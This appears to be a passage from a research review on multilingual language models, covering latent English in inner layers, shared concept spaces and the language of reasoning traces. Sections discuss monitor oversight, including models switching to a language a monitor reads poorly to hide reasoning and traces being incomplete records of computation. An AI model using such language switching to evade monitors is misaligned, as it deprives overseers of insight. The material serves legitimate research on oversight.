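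This result has two possible readings. On the translation reading, the model turns *fleur* into the English word "flower" and then turns that into 花. On the concept-space reading, the middle layers represent the concept of a flower, along with much else about the prompt, and the closest word to that concept is English because the model learned its concepts mostly from English text.

Wendler and colleagues prefer the concept-space reading, mainly because the token energy is low. They describe the model as working in "concepts that are biased toward English". They sketch the space as a globe with words along the equator, English on one side and Chinese on the other. Position from front to back represents meaning, such as how sweet something is, and height represents everything that doesn't affect the next word. A state starts near the pole, moves down towards the right meaning, and then travels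 along the equator to the Chinese side. It is nearer to the English words on the way because they have the stronger meaning component, but it doesn't have to reach one.

Under the translation reading, the model resembles Weinreich's subordinate bilingual, while the concept-space reading matches the shared store of the Revised Hierarchical Model. The two readings differ on meanings that English has no word for. For example, Bengali has separate words for a father's brother and a mother's brother. A model that translated both as "uncle" would lose the distinction, while a model with a shared concept space could keep it, though perhaps less clearly than one that English has words for.

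### Whole sentences and steering

Single words are a narrow test. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, had four larger models continue sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each generated word appeared in the lens's predictions. In Mandarin, it did for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Aya's developer trained it on 23 languages, the most of the four. Some matches in Dutch, French and German mean little because the word is spelled the same in English, as *water* is in Dutch.

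The matches were mostly nouns and verbs. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the words for water, lake and sun appeared first in English, but *du* and *le* did not. This fits a shared store of concepts better than literal translation, because grammatical words carry little meaning and their use varies between languages. A model that composed an English sentence first should also have produced "of" and "the".

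Schut and colleagues nonetheless conclude that models make their main decisions in a space centred on English, and their best evidence comes from steering. While the model wrote, they added a steering vector to its internal states. A steering vector is a direction that represents a topic, such as "love" as opposed to "hate". They computed vectors in all five languages and counted an attempt as a success if the target word appeared in a coherent sentence. English vectors generally worked best, even when the prompt and output were in another language that had its own vector. They argue that vectors from every language should work about equally well if the space favoured no language.

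That rules out a perfectly neutral space, but it doesn't show that the model translates. If concepts are shared and the model links English words to them most strongly, a vector computed from English text will capture the concept more cleanly than one computed from Dutch. The vectors for the same topic in different languages were fairly similar, particularly in the early middle layers. When the researchers blended the states for "the capital of Canada" in English and in Dutch, the model still answered Ottawa about as accurately as before, but the blend changed which language it answered in, with a tendency towards English.

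### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

Seeing "flower" in a middle layer does not show that the model uses it. A technique called activation patching tests this by copying a state from one run of the model into another and checking what changes in the output. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied it to Llama-2-7B. One prompt asked for the German word for *book* in Italian, and another asked for the French word for *lemon* in Chinese. They copied the state at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time:

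- In roughly the first 12 layers, the copy made no difference and the model still wrote *lemon* in Chinese.
- From layer 12 to about layer 16, the model wrote *lemon* in Italian.
- After that, it wrote *book* in Italian.

At the end of the prompt, the model determines the output language before the concept, and a researcher can change either without changing the other. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study of factual recall that found the concept was determined first.

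They then tested whether the concept itself depends on the input language. They collected the states for *book* from five translation prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian inputs, averaged them, and put the average in place of *lemon* in the French-to-Chinese prompt. If every state consists of a concept *z*(book) plus something specific to its language, averaging keeps the concept and blurs the rest:

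average state = *z*(book) + average of the five language parts

When the model received a state averaged over prompts in different languages, it wrote the Chinese for *book* with a higher probability than when it received the state from a single prompt. If concept and language were inseparable, the averaging should have muddled the state instead. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages. Six other models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, gave the same result.

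This is strong evidence that the languages share something, but the shared element could be an English word. If Llama-2 had turned all five inputs into the English *book*, the average would have preserved that just as well. Dumas and colleagues also used only simple concepts, and they name the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods, as the kind of word they did not test. A shared concept and a shared English word should predict different results for such words.

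*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, November 2026) helps to separate English from the content in an experiment on three newer models, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Qian and Scherrer looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the last state of the successful prompt into the failing one. As a control, they copied in the state from a successful translation of an unrelated sentence.

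In Gemma, both copies switched the output to English at layers 15 and 16, and whether the sentences matched made no measurable difference. From layer 17, the matching state also began to supply the content. On a reading test with four options, copying the state from a version of the question that the model had answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying the state from an unrelated question never gave accuracy better than about chance. In Qwen and Llama, the content also began to carry over one layer after the output switched to English, although the change was more gradual in Llama.

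English can therefore be present in a state before that state contains anything to translate, which is some evidence against the translation reading. However, the successful prompts had asked for English, so the switch is better evidence of when such a request takes effect than of a default to English. The researchers also changed only the state at the last token, and the content may already have been present at earlier ones.

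Transplanting concept directions between languages does not always work so well. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) found that adding these directions in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B shifted the models' word choices systematically but only to a limited extent. The size of the shift varied with the language pair and with how the words split into tokens.

### Models trained on less English

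If Llama-2's inner layers favour English because of the model's training text, a model trained on a different mixture of languages should have a different latent language. In *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-2 with models specialised in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic. Some of these were English-centred models given further training in the new language, while others were trained on a balanced mixture from the start.

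On fill-in-the-blank sentences, Llama-2's middle layers favoured English. Models with further training showed both languages, usually with English ahead, and balanced models mostly used the language they specialised in. The one partial exception was Lucie, a balanced French model that sometimes gave English words a higher probability, probably because French and English share many spellings.

The Japanese models give the most detailed picture. According to an earlier version of the study, *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024), Swallow is Llama-2 trained on another 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese, while LLM-jp was trained from the start on equal parts of English and Japanese. LLM-jp's middle layers favoured Japanese over English when the model had to produce Chinese, but English when it had to produce French. In one French-to-Chinese example from the later version, the word for *preparation*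 appeared in Japanese before Chinese. A model that translated everything into one pivot language would not change pivots when the target language changed. A concept space could produce this pattern if related languages lay close together in it.

An English-centred concept space can carry assumptions as well as meanings, even when the question and answer are entirely in Japanese. Zhong and colleagues wrote 49 questions whose answers depend on the country, and asked them about "our country" without naming it. When they asked in Japanese for the longest river, Llama-2's middle layers leaned towards the Mississippi. Later layers moved towards a Japanese context, but the final answer still did not fit Japan. Models specialised in Japanese adjusted better.

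It is less clear that a model benefits from keeping to one latent language. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) measured how consistently the later layers of three models kept to one language when the prompt included distracting text in various languages. On English questions about geography and culture with English distractions, greater consistency went with higher accuracy in LLM-jp-3 but lower accuracy in Gemma 3. Qwen2.5's latent language was English in nearly every condition, including on Japanese and Chinese questions. However, it answered almost none of the Japanese and Chinese questions correctly, so those results are little evidence of how it works when it succeeds.

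Several languages can also appear at once. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) gave English recordings and prompts to a model that answers questions about sound. For a music clip, the word for music appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian in the same stretch of layers. Across 948 clips, the top-ranked word was English in 52.6% of readings and Chinese in 38.5%. Transcription or translation into English would not explain why Chinese words ranked first so often.

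### A shared space without the lens

Researchers can also look for shared concepts by comparing states directly, without converting them into words. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, did this with NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages, in a version with 600 million parameters. The study takes its question from the bilingual theories, and cites both the Revised Hierarchical Model and BIA+. It covers 101 basic concepts, such as water, dog and night, in 135 languages. Mathewson treated the state for concept *c* in language *ℓ* as a sum:

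state(*c*, *ℓ*) = overall average + concept part(*c*) + language shift(*ℓ*) + remainder(*c*, *ℓ*)

The model's state for a word combines a concept part that is the same in every language, a language shift that is the same for every word in a language, and a remainder. When the model read each word alone, the concept accounted for 44.7% of the variation between states, the language for 25.7% and the remainder for 29.6%.

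Mathewson then compared the distance between different concepts with the distance between translations of the same concept. On the raw states, the ratio was 1.15, barely above the 1.01 that shuffled labels would give, so differences between languages nearly hid differences in meaning. After Mathewson subtracted each language's shift, the ratio rose to 2.46. It was 2.60 when the comparison covered only languages with different scripts, so shared spelling cannot explain the result.

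Some concepts matched across languages much better than others. On a scale where 1 means a full match across all languages, words for people averaged 0.77 and words for nature 0.72, compared with 0.54 for verbs and 0.45 for pronouns and similar words. *Night* scored 0.91 and *louse* 0.12. These scores are for words placed in an English sentence, which raised them somewhat, but the ranking was similar for words alone. The remainder and the low scores support Brysbaert and Duyck's point that some features of meaning belong to one language. They are also a reason for caution about concepts such as deception, which are not on the list and are less concrete than *night* or *dog*.

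NLLB-200 is a favourable case, because Meta trained it to translate between all these languages, which it could hardly do without some common representation. General language models have no such requirement, but *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) found shared English-Mandarin concepts in Llama and Qwen3 models. It measured how much the concepts active for a sentence overlapped with those active for its translation, then subtracted the overlap between unrelated sentences. The remaining overlap was close to zero in GPT-2, an older model trained mainly on English, and clearly higher in the multilingual models. It peaked at layer 7 in Qwen3-4B, layer 8 in Qwen3-8B and layer 10 in Qwen3-32B, all well before the middle. In Llama-2, the logit lens showed nothing intelligible that early.

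These results, together with the switching pivots and the low token energy, favour the concept-space reading. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) reaches a similar view by studying models' parameters, finding that models develop a small core of parameters that serves every language. "Thinking in English" is still a fair way to say that the concept space lies close to English in English-centred models, but the space consists of concepts rather than English words.

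### What the lens can miss or distort

Much of the evidence for an English latent language depends on one method, which can skew the results. It applies directions that the model learned for its last layer to states that later layers would still change. It also expresses every state as a set of words, so it returns a nearest word even when the state doesn't represent any word. If English has more single-token words than Bengali, English has more chances to be nearest. The method also can't detect anything outside the token directions, including intermediate results that only later layers use.

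An alternative, the tuned lens, corrects each layer's state before decoding it. For every layer, researchers train a small transformation to predict the model's final state from that layer's state. This gives more readable results, but Wendler and colleagues avoided it because a transformation trained to predict a Chinese answer will learn to turn English-like states into Chinese ones. That would hide the intermediate use of English they were looking for.

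Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared the two lenses with a third method that involves no vocabulary. They recorded a model's states on text in each language, fitted a cluster to each language's states, and checked which cluster a new state most resembled. On exam questions in ten languages other than English, the plain logit lens assigned much more probability to English, while the tuned lens and the clusters favoured the language of the question for the same states. The gap between the plain lens and the clusters was widest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. Further training to follow instructions changed little.

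The clusters are also biased, because the researchers built them from the language of the input, so they may simply detect traces of that language. Nobody can observe a latent language directly, so there is no correct answer to check the methods against. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that each method captures a different aspect of the computation. They tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and left out very low-resource languages.

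Their finding weakens any claim that relies only on the lens, such as the exact share of words that pass through English. It weakens the evidence for shared concepts much less, because patching, steering and Mathewson's comparison do not depend on decoding states into words. All of these methods require access to a model's internal states, so outside researchers have applied them to open models and not to the strongest closed ones.

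### What shared concepts would give oversight

Suppose that Mathewson's sum also described how a chat model represents requests. The state for a request would be a meaning *c* plus a shift *ℓ* for its language, and a harmfulness direction computed from Bengali prompts would be:

*d*(bn) = [*c*(harmful) + *ℓ*(bn)] − [*c*(harmless) + *ℓ*(bn)] = *c*(harmful) − *c*(harmless) = *d*(en)

The language shift cancels, so a direction computed in English would work in Bengali, but the threshold for raising an alarm might still be wrong. The reading for a Bengali request would be *d* · *c* + *d* · *ℓ*(bn), and the second term shifts every Bengali reading by the same amount. A developer could correct for this by giving the model the same harmless requests in both languages and comparing the average readings. Harmful prompts in Bengali would then be needed only to check the result.

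In practice the cancellation would be approximate, because the remainder in Mathewson's sum does not cancel. Experiments on refusal can test whether the harmfulness directions of real chat models line up across languages. But shared concepts make it reasonable to expect that a safeguard that reads internal states could carry over to other languages with modest adjustment.

The same expectation does not extend to the written trace. The middle layers of many models lie closer to English, but this does not mean that an English trace is closer to what the model computed. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an English-centred path in the hidden predictions of reasoning models. But the lens shows how a model arrives at a single token during one pass through its layers. A trace is a long series of tokens, and the shared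 space does not determine which of its concepts the model will write down. In the ibuprofen example, the middle layers could represent the uncle's authority in the same way whether the trace was in English or Bengali, and the trace could leave him out in either language.

The layers also contain information that appears in the text late or not at all. When Llama-3.1-70B was writing a Dutch sentence about people who grow their own food, Schut and colleagues found the English word "growing" in its layers several tokens before it wrote the Dutch verb *kweken*. And when Llama-2 translates the French word *fleur* into Chinese, it writes 花, and the text doesn't show that earlier layers favoured the English word "flower".

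## Which language the reasoning is written in, and what happens when it is moved to another

The representations in many models' inner layers are closest to English, but the written reasoning is ordinary output, so a model can produce it in any language it can write. Whether the woman in Dhaka gets English or Bengali reasoning depends on her question, the wording of the prompt and the model's training. The language affects how readable the reasoning is and often how well the model answers.

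### Measuring the language of a trace

Zhao and colleagues split each reasoning trace into sentences and identify the language of each sentence with a program called GlotLID. They report the share of sentences in the prompt's language as the compliance rate. For a Bengali prompt, a trace with 18 Bengali sentences out of 20 scores 90%.

The measured share of a language depends heavily on whether one counts sentences or tokens. In one set of traces, 94% of the sentences were identified as Bengali but only 8% of the tokens. Zhao and colleagues think the gap arises mostly because a program struggles to identify a language from a single token, and partly because sentences contain borrowed and quoted words.

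Other studies use cruder measures. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assigns one language to each whole trace, and warns that short mathematical expressions can mislead the detector. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) counts a trace as Japanese if it contains a single character of hiragana, a script that only Japanese uses. Because the measures differ, small differences between the studies' results mean little.

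A compliance rate also doesn't measure anything about the answer. A model may reason in the requested language and get the problem wrong, or solve it while reasoning in another language. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) therefore scores trace language, answer language and accuracy separately.

### English and Chinese by default

Qi and colleagues tested six open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and science questions in 11 languages and told them which language to think in. Four were distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's traces. The largest of these, R1-Qwen-32B, reasoned in the requested language only 46% of the time on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

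When the question was in French and the prompt asked for French reasoning, 97% of the model's traces were in English. With Japanese, 80% were in Chinese and only 9% in Japanese. With Swahili, three-quarters were in English. But with Bengali, 98% were in Bengali. The web has far more French than Bengali, so the amount of text available in a language can't alone explain which requests the model follows. The full-size R1, with 671 billion parameters, also failed to reason in French when asked.

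The same model can behave differently on other questions. When Zhao and colleagues asked R1-Qwen-32B to reason in Bengali about general-knowledge questions, only 17% of its sentences were in Bengali. The two teams used different questions, instructions and detectors, and any of these could explain the gap. A developer who checks the trace language on one kind of question can't assume it will be the same on another.

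The drift towards English and Chinese probably starts with the training text, since Qi and colleagues point out that these are its two most common languages. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, found that answers mostly stayed in the prompt language even when traces did not. They suggest that this is because training usually rewards or corrects only the answer, so a model can reason in whatever language leads it to a right answer. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) describes a similar result from 18 languages. General-purpose models kept to the language of the input more than 95% of the time, while reasoning models did so much less often, especially in their traces.

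### Asking for a language or supplying the first words

The simplest way to get a model to reason in German is to add the German for "Please always think in German" to the prompt. A developer can also start the trace in German, by putting a German sentence meaning "By request, I will begin to think in German" straight after the marker that opens it. Zhao's and Qi's teams both call this prompt hacking. The model continues from the text so far, so it will probably carry on in German.

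Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods on general-knowledge questions in 15 languages. For Bengali, the results were:

| Model | Bengali sentences when asked | Bengali sentences with opening supplied | Accuracy when asked | Accuracy with opening supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 3% | 97% | 24% | 14% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 20% | 92% | 34% | 27% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 1% | 81% | 35% | 25% |
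| R1-Qwen-14B | 2% | 94% | 56% | 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 91% | 69% | 52% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 17% | 91% | 54% | 49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 85% | 51% | 65% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 1% | 91% | 51% | 62% |

Supplying the opening worked for every model, but it usually made the answers worse. R1-Qwen-14B fell 22 percentage points to 34%, not far above the 25% it would get by guessing on these four-option questions. But Qwen3-32B and R1-Llama-70B, two of the three largest models, improved. Part of their gain may come from a low starting point, since both did worse than the smaller Qwen3-14B when merely asked.

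The contrast is weaker on school mathematics. R1-Qwen-14B wrote 71% of its sentences in Bengali when asked to and 85% when given a Bengali opening. Its accuracy fell only from 72% to 67%.

Qi and colleagues also found that accuracy fell more on harder problems. Averaged over their 11 languages, an opening phrase raised R1-Qwen-32B's use of the requested language on AIME problems from 46% to 98% and cut its accuracy from 26% to 17%. Accuracy also fell on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 40% to 33%, but rose on school mathematics from 70% to 72%. Larger models generally lost a smaller share of their accuracy than small ones, but all six models lost some on the hard questions.

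*Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) started reasoning traces with a single word, such as "D'accord" for French or "Sawa" for Swahili. On school mathematics, this made the model reason in the user's language much more often, with only a small loss of accuracy.

### Whether a model can choose its trace language

A developer supplies the opening phrase, but oversight also depends on whether a model can switch languages by itself. A model that could switch to a language its monitor reads badly would have a way to hide its reasoning.

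OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports tests of a similar ability. The company ran 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a benchmark question with an instruction about the trace. The frontier models followed the instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. Often a model wrote in its trace that it was not following the instruction, then continued not to follow it. Telling models that someone was monitoring them slightly raised the rate at which they complied.

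The instructions OpenAI describes are to write only in lowercase, avoid certain words, and add particular words or phrases. None concerns the language of the trace, so the low scores don't show that models can't change it. Open models vary widely in how often they reason in the language requested. R1-Qwen-32B followed 46% of requests for a trace language on competition problems, while Qwen3-32B wrote almost none of its reasoning in German, French or Spanish when asked to on general-knowledge questions.

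Both lines of research suggest that models have less control over their reasoning when it is longer or the problem is harder. OpenAI found that models lose control of their traces as they reason for longer, and R1-Qwen-32B followed 94% of language requests on school mathematics but 46% on the harder AIME problems. If that holds generally, models would be least able to keep to an unusual language during long reasoning. But all of these tests measure whether a model follows a user's instructions, and a model with its own incentive to switch languages might behave differently.

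### Training a model to reason in another language

An opening phrase leaves the model's abilities unchanged. Qi and colleagues tested further training, using just 100 worked solutions each in Japanese, Thai and Telugu to train R1-Qwen-7B. The model's use of the requested language rose to nearly 100% for Thai and Telugu and to about 80% for Japanese, but its accuracy fell. With 250 examples, accuracy barely recovered.

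Longer training considerably reduces the performance lost when reasoning is moved to another language. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with the method DeepSeek used for R1. This method makes above-average attempts more likely. Each correct answer earned a reward, plus a bonus half as large if the reasoning was in the target language. The target language was English in some runs and the language of the prompt in others.

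Models that reasoned in English still did better, but only by 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The gap was clearly larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, German, Chinese or Japanese. Training in one language also sometimes caused large losses in other languages or on other tasks.

These averages come from favourable cases. A reward can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally, so Dobler and colleagues trained a model to reason in a language only if at least 2.5% of its traces were in that language beforehand. This ruled out most languages for the Qwen3 models that had already learned to reason, but not for the base versions, which had only learned to predict text.

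Training a model to reason in one language can also affect how it handles questions in others. When models trained to reason in one language received questions in a language they had not trained on, they wrote 51% of their traces in the training language and only 35% in the language of the question. A model trained to reason in Thai could therefore reason in Thai about an Italian question, which would suit neither the user nor an English-reading monitor.

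Jinnai trained a model to reason consistently in Japanese, starting from Qwen-3-Swallow-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B with extra training on Japanese text. Jinnai first had it imitate some translated reasoning traces, then rewarded it for reasoning in Japanese and answering correctly. The finished model, CAT-Thinking, reasoned in Japanese on every question in every test, including questions entirely in English. The Swallow version had needed a few hundred steps to start reasoning in Japanese, but when Jinnai applied the first stages of the same training to the ordinary Qwen3-8B, only 3.1% of its traces contained any Japanese after 15,000 steps.

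Jinnai concludes that the extra Japanese text was necessary. But Dobler and colleagues found that, even without such text, the base versions of Qwen3 produced enough reasoning in other languages for a reward to strengthen. This suggests that the later training that taught Qwen3-8B to reason may have made it reason in English so consistently that it produced no Japanese reasoning to reward.

CAT-Thinking was competitive with English-reasoning models on most English benchmarks but fell behind on Japanese versions of science and mathematics questions. Jinnai suspects this is because most of the training questions were in English, even though the traces were in Japanese.

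Training also had an unintended effect on the traces. CAT-Thinking opened 84.8% of them with a question in Japanese about whether it was permitted to solve this kind of problem, even when the problem was ordinary mathematics. A monitor could mistake the question for a sign that the model had detected something improper, when training had only reinforced a habit.

### Traces that mix languages

Many traces are in more than one language. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that starts counting multiples of 60 in English, continues in Chinese and returns to English for the conclusion. They identified the language of every line in such traces and measured the mixture by its entropy, where *p*(*ℓ*) is the share of language *ℓ*:

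*H* = −Σ *p*(*ℓ*) log *p*(*ℓ*)

A trace in one language has an entropy of 0. A trace that is 50% English, 30% Chinese and 20% French has an entropy of about 1.03, using natural logarithms.

The researchers tested models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Google on general-knowledge questions in 15 languages and on logic puzzles in six. In the puzzles, some people always lie and others always tell the truth, and adding people makes the puzzle harder. Models mixed languages most when the prompt was in a language other than English or Chinese. R1-Llama-70B wrote its reasoning on Arabic puzzles in a mixture of Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese.

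Models mixed languages more on harder puzzles and harder mathematics. R1-Llama-70B's entropy rose from 0.11 on elementary-level mathematics to 0.32 at high school level and 0.39 at college level. Mixing was also more common in science and mathematics than in the humanities. The one closed model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, mixed more than any of the open ones on these technical subjects. The full R1 still mixed languages, even though DeepSeek had rewarded it for keeping to one.

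Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, traced the habit to a stage of training. They gave Chinese versions of 500 mathematics problems to successive models from the Qwen family and counted those where the model switched between Chinese and English at least once:

| Model | Training | Problems with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Predicting text | 14.8% |
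| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | The same, then imitating good replies and learning from human ratings | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Also rewards for correct answers | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | A later version of the preview | 29.2% |

With English prompts, even QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages on only 0.6% of problems. The researchers also followed a smaller model through its training, and it mixed languages more as training went on. Its attempts that mixed languages tended to score better than its other attempts at the same question. A training method that reinforces above-average attempts would therefore reinforce mixing without anyone intending it.

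Contrary to DeepSeek's own account, Li and colleagues found that the released version of R1, which was trained with a language reward, switched languages more often (on 27.1% of problems) than the first version, which was trained without one (10.9%). They suggest that their settings may be responsible, since they had the models always pick the most probable token.

Some switches have an obvious use. QwQ-32B-Preview put English technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity" into Chinese sentences, and it used the English "undefined", which is one token and less ambiguous than the Chinese alternatives. It also switched entirely to English when its reasoning stalled or it identified a possible mistake. Someone who read only the Chinese parts would miss the reasoning about possible errors in the solution.

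### Whether mixing helps

To test whether mixing languages improves answers, Li and colleagues blocked all English words while the model reasoned about Chinese prompts. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on the 500 mathematics problems but rose on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. The researchers think the model knew the examination material better in Chinese but switched to English out of habit.

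They then trained a small classifier on the model's internal states to predict whether a switch would help or harm. Using it to guide switching raised accuracy by 2.92 points. This suggests that some switches help, but the 5.6-point loss from the block may overstate how much. The block also removed set phrases such as "Final Answer", which the model usually wrote in English, so part of the loss may come from disrupting the format.

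Wang and colleagues instead restricted models to whole scripts, and got larger effects. On Hindi puzzles, forcing three of the R1 models to reason in the Latin alphabet raised accuracy by 44% to 115%, while forcing them to reason in the Hindi script gave the worst results. The pattern was the same for Arabic and Japanese puzzles, but on English, French and Chinese puzzles, models did best when reasoning in the puzzle's own script. Allowing both Latin and Chinese characters was no better than allowing only one of them. So for Hindi puzzles, the benefit seems to come from access to a language the model is strong in, rather than from mixing languages.

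### Mixing and the inner layers

Wang and colleagues also compared the traces with the models' inner layers. They applied the logit lens to three R1 models and noted the script of the top-ranked token in each layer. When R1-Llama-70B worked on Hindi puzzles, Latin script dominated the inner layers, and Hindi script appeared only in the last few. As the puzzles got harder, the share of Latin script rose in both the layers and the traces. For Arabic and Hindi, the correlation between these two shares ranged from 0.72 to nearly 1 across the three models. They conclude that mixing reflects the model's internal preferences.

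That is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. It compares averages at seven difficulty levels, and two quantities that both rise with difficulty will correlate whether or not one causes the other. The plain logit lens also tends to overstate the presence of English, as Bayazit and colleagues found.

Jinnai's results limit the conclusion further. On English science questions, the lens showed that CAT-Thinking and the Swallow model it came from leaned towards English to a similar extent through most of their layers. They diverged in the last few layers, and CAT-Thinking then wrote in Japanese while Swallow wrote in English. This suggests that models with similar inner layers can write their traces in different languages, so a developer who found English in the middle layers could not infer the language of the trace, or infer the language of the middle layers from the trace.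 The test covered only the first token of each trace and could not distinguish Japanese from Chinese.

### Swapping traces between languages

A trace in a weak language may be worse reasoning, or it may be sound reasoning that the model then reads badly. Zhao and colleagues investigated by swapping traces. They gave R1-Qwen-14B a school mathematics problem in one language together with the trace it had written for the same problem in another. The model then had to answer directly from the two. The 250 problems exist in 11 languages, and the researchers made three kinds of swap:

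- **Traces written on request.** The model had merely been asked to reason in the prompt language. Most of these traces were in that language, but only 42% of the sentences for Swahili problems were in Swahili, and only 2% of those for Telugu problems were in Telugu.
- **Traces with a supplied opening.** These were mostly in the prompt language, including 82% of sentences for Telugu.
- **Translated traces.** The researchers put the traces with supplied openings into English with Google Translate before swapping them, so that every trace was in the same language.

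They also measured whether the model still got the same questions right. Let *C*(*l*) be the set of questions it answers correctly in language *l* with its own trace, and *C*(*l′*→*l*) the set it answers correctly in *l* with the trace from language *l′*. The consistency is the number of questions in both sets, divided by the number in at least one:

*CO*(*l′*, *l*) = |*C*(*l*) ∩ *C*(*l′*→*l*)| / |*C*(*l*) ∪ *C*(*l′*→*l*)|

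Suppose the model answers questions 1, 2, 3 and 4 correctly with its own traces, and questions 3, 4 and 5 correctly with borrowed traces. Two questions are in both sets and five are in at least one, so the consistency is 2/5, or 0.4. Swapping in the other direction can give a different score, because it changes the answers to a different set of prompts.

Consistency was higher between similar languages, such as English and German, and between languages with plenty of training text. For Bengali and French it was 0.61 when the traces were written on request. A low score does not prove that two traces reason differently, because consistency partly reflects accuracy. If accuracy falls from 0.88 to 0.40, consistency can't exceed 0.40 / 0.88, or about 0.45, even if every remaining correct answer was correct before.

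The accuracy results are striking by themselves. With supplied openings, Chinese and Telugu compare as follows:

| | Telugu trace | Chinese trace |
|---|---|---|
| Telugu question | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| Chinese question | 0.40 | 0.88 |

Replacing a Telugu reasoning trace with a Chinese one raised accuracy by 59 percentage points on Telugu questions and by 48 points on Chinese ones. With the Chinese trace, the language of the question hardly affected accuracy. A complete trace normally contains the solution, so the model could take the answer from it without understanding much of a Telugu question.

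When the trace was in Telugu, the language of the question did affect accuracy. With the same trace, the model answered 40% of the questions correctly in Chinese and 28% in Telugu. With Swahili traces, it answered 33% correctly in English and 26% in Swahili. This is probably because a poor trace leaves part of the problem unsolved, and the model can solve more of the rest when the question is in a language it handles well.

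In such cases the trace is not a complete record of how the model reached its answer. The same Telugu trace can lead to different answers depending on whether the question was in Chinese or Telugu, and a monitor that saw only the trace would miss the difference between the questions. The same could happen whenever a model reasons in one language about a question in another, as when the woman in Dhaka asks in Bengali and the model reasons in English. Judging by the Chinese traces, a strong English trace should make the effect small, but this evidence comes from a single model of 14 billion parameters on school mathematics.

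When the researchers translated Swahili or Telugu traces into English and gave them to the model with questions in other languages, it usually did better than with the originals. The steps were supposedly the same, so the model seems to use reasoning better when it reads it in English. This is what we would expect if the model linked Swahili only weakly to shared concepts, since even sound reasoning would lose something when the model read it back in Swahili. But machine translation can also tidy up garbled sentences, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

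### Reading the question or writing the reasoning

The model wrote its Chinese traces after reading Chinese questions and its Telugu traces after reading Telugu ones. The Telugu traces could therefore be poor because the model misread the questions or because it reasons badly in Telugu, and the swaps don't distinguish between these explanations.

Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, separated the two by changing one language at a time. In one experiment they trained several models on 20,000 English traces and tested them on translated mathematics problems, harder than the school ones. The model built on Qwen3-8B-Base had these accuracies:

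| Language | Question and trace in English | Question in the language, trace in English | Question and trace in the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 94.6% | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| Chinese | 94.6% | 96.0% | 70.6% |
| Telugu | 94.6% | 90.2% | 30.0% |
| Swahili | 94.6% | 71.4% | 21.2% |

For Telugu, changing the language of the question lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, and changing the language of the trace as well lowered it by another 60.2. The model could handle Telugu questions well but could not sustain long reasoning in Telugu. It had been trained on long reasoning only in English, which may have widened the gap. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) also found that accuracy dropped substantially when the question stayed in English and only the language of the trace changed.

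*Isolating the Language Shell* (2026) summarises other work that traces much of the gap between languages to models misunderstanding non-English questions before they start to reason. Zhao and colleagues' figures for R1-Qwen-14B fit this view. On school mathematics, the model got 93% right in English. On Telugu questions, it got 40% right when almost none of its reasoning was in Telugu, and 28% when most of it was. So most of the drop from the English score was not due to reasoning in Telugu.

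The two findings are easier to reconcile if the length of the reasoning matters. A school problem takes a few steps, so the main obstacle is understanding it. A competition problem can take thousands of words, which gives a model that writes Telugu poorly many more chances to make mistakes. Barua and colleagues report evidence that length explains the difference, and even some cases where reasoning in the question's language did better than reasoning in English.

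Pretraining matters as well. With the older Qwen2.5-7B, which covers fewer languages, average accuracy outside English was 80.4% with English traces and 32.3% with traces in the language of the question. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the figures were 90.4% and 62.0%. Further pretraining of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics in English and Chinese left accuracy with English traces almost unchanged, but it cut accuracy with traces in the question's language to 12.6% and hurt reasoning even in Chinese.

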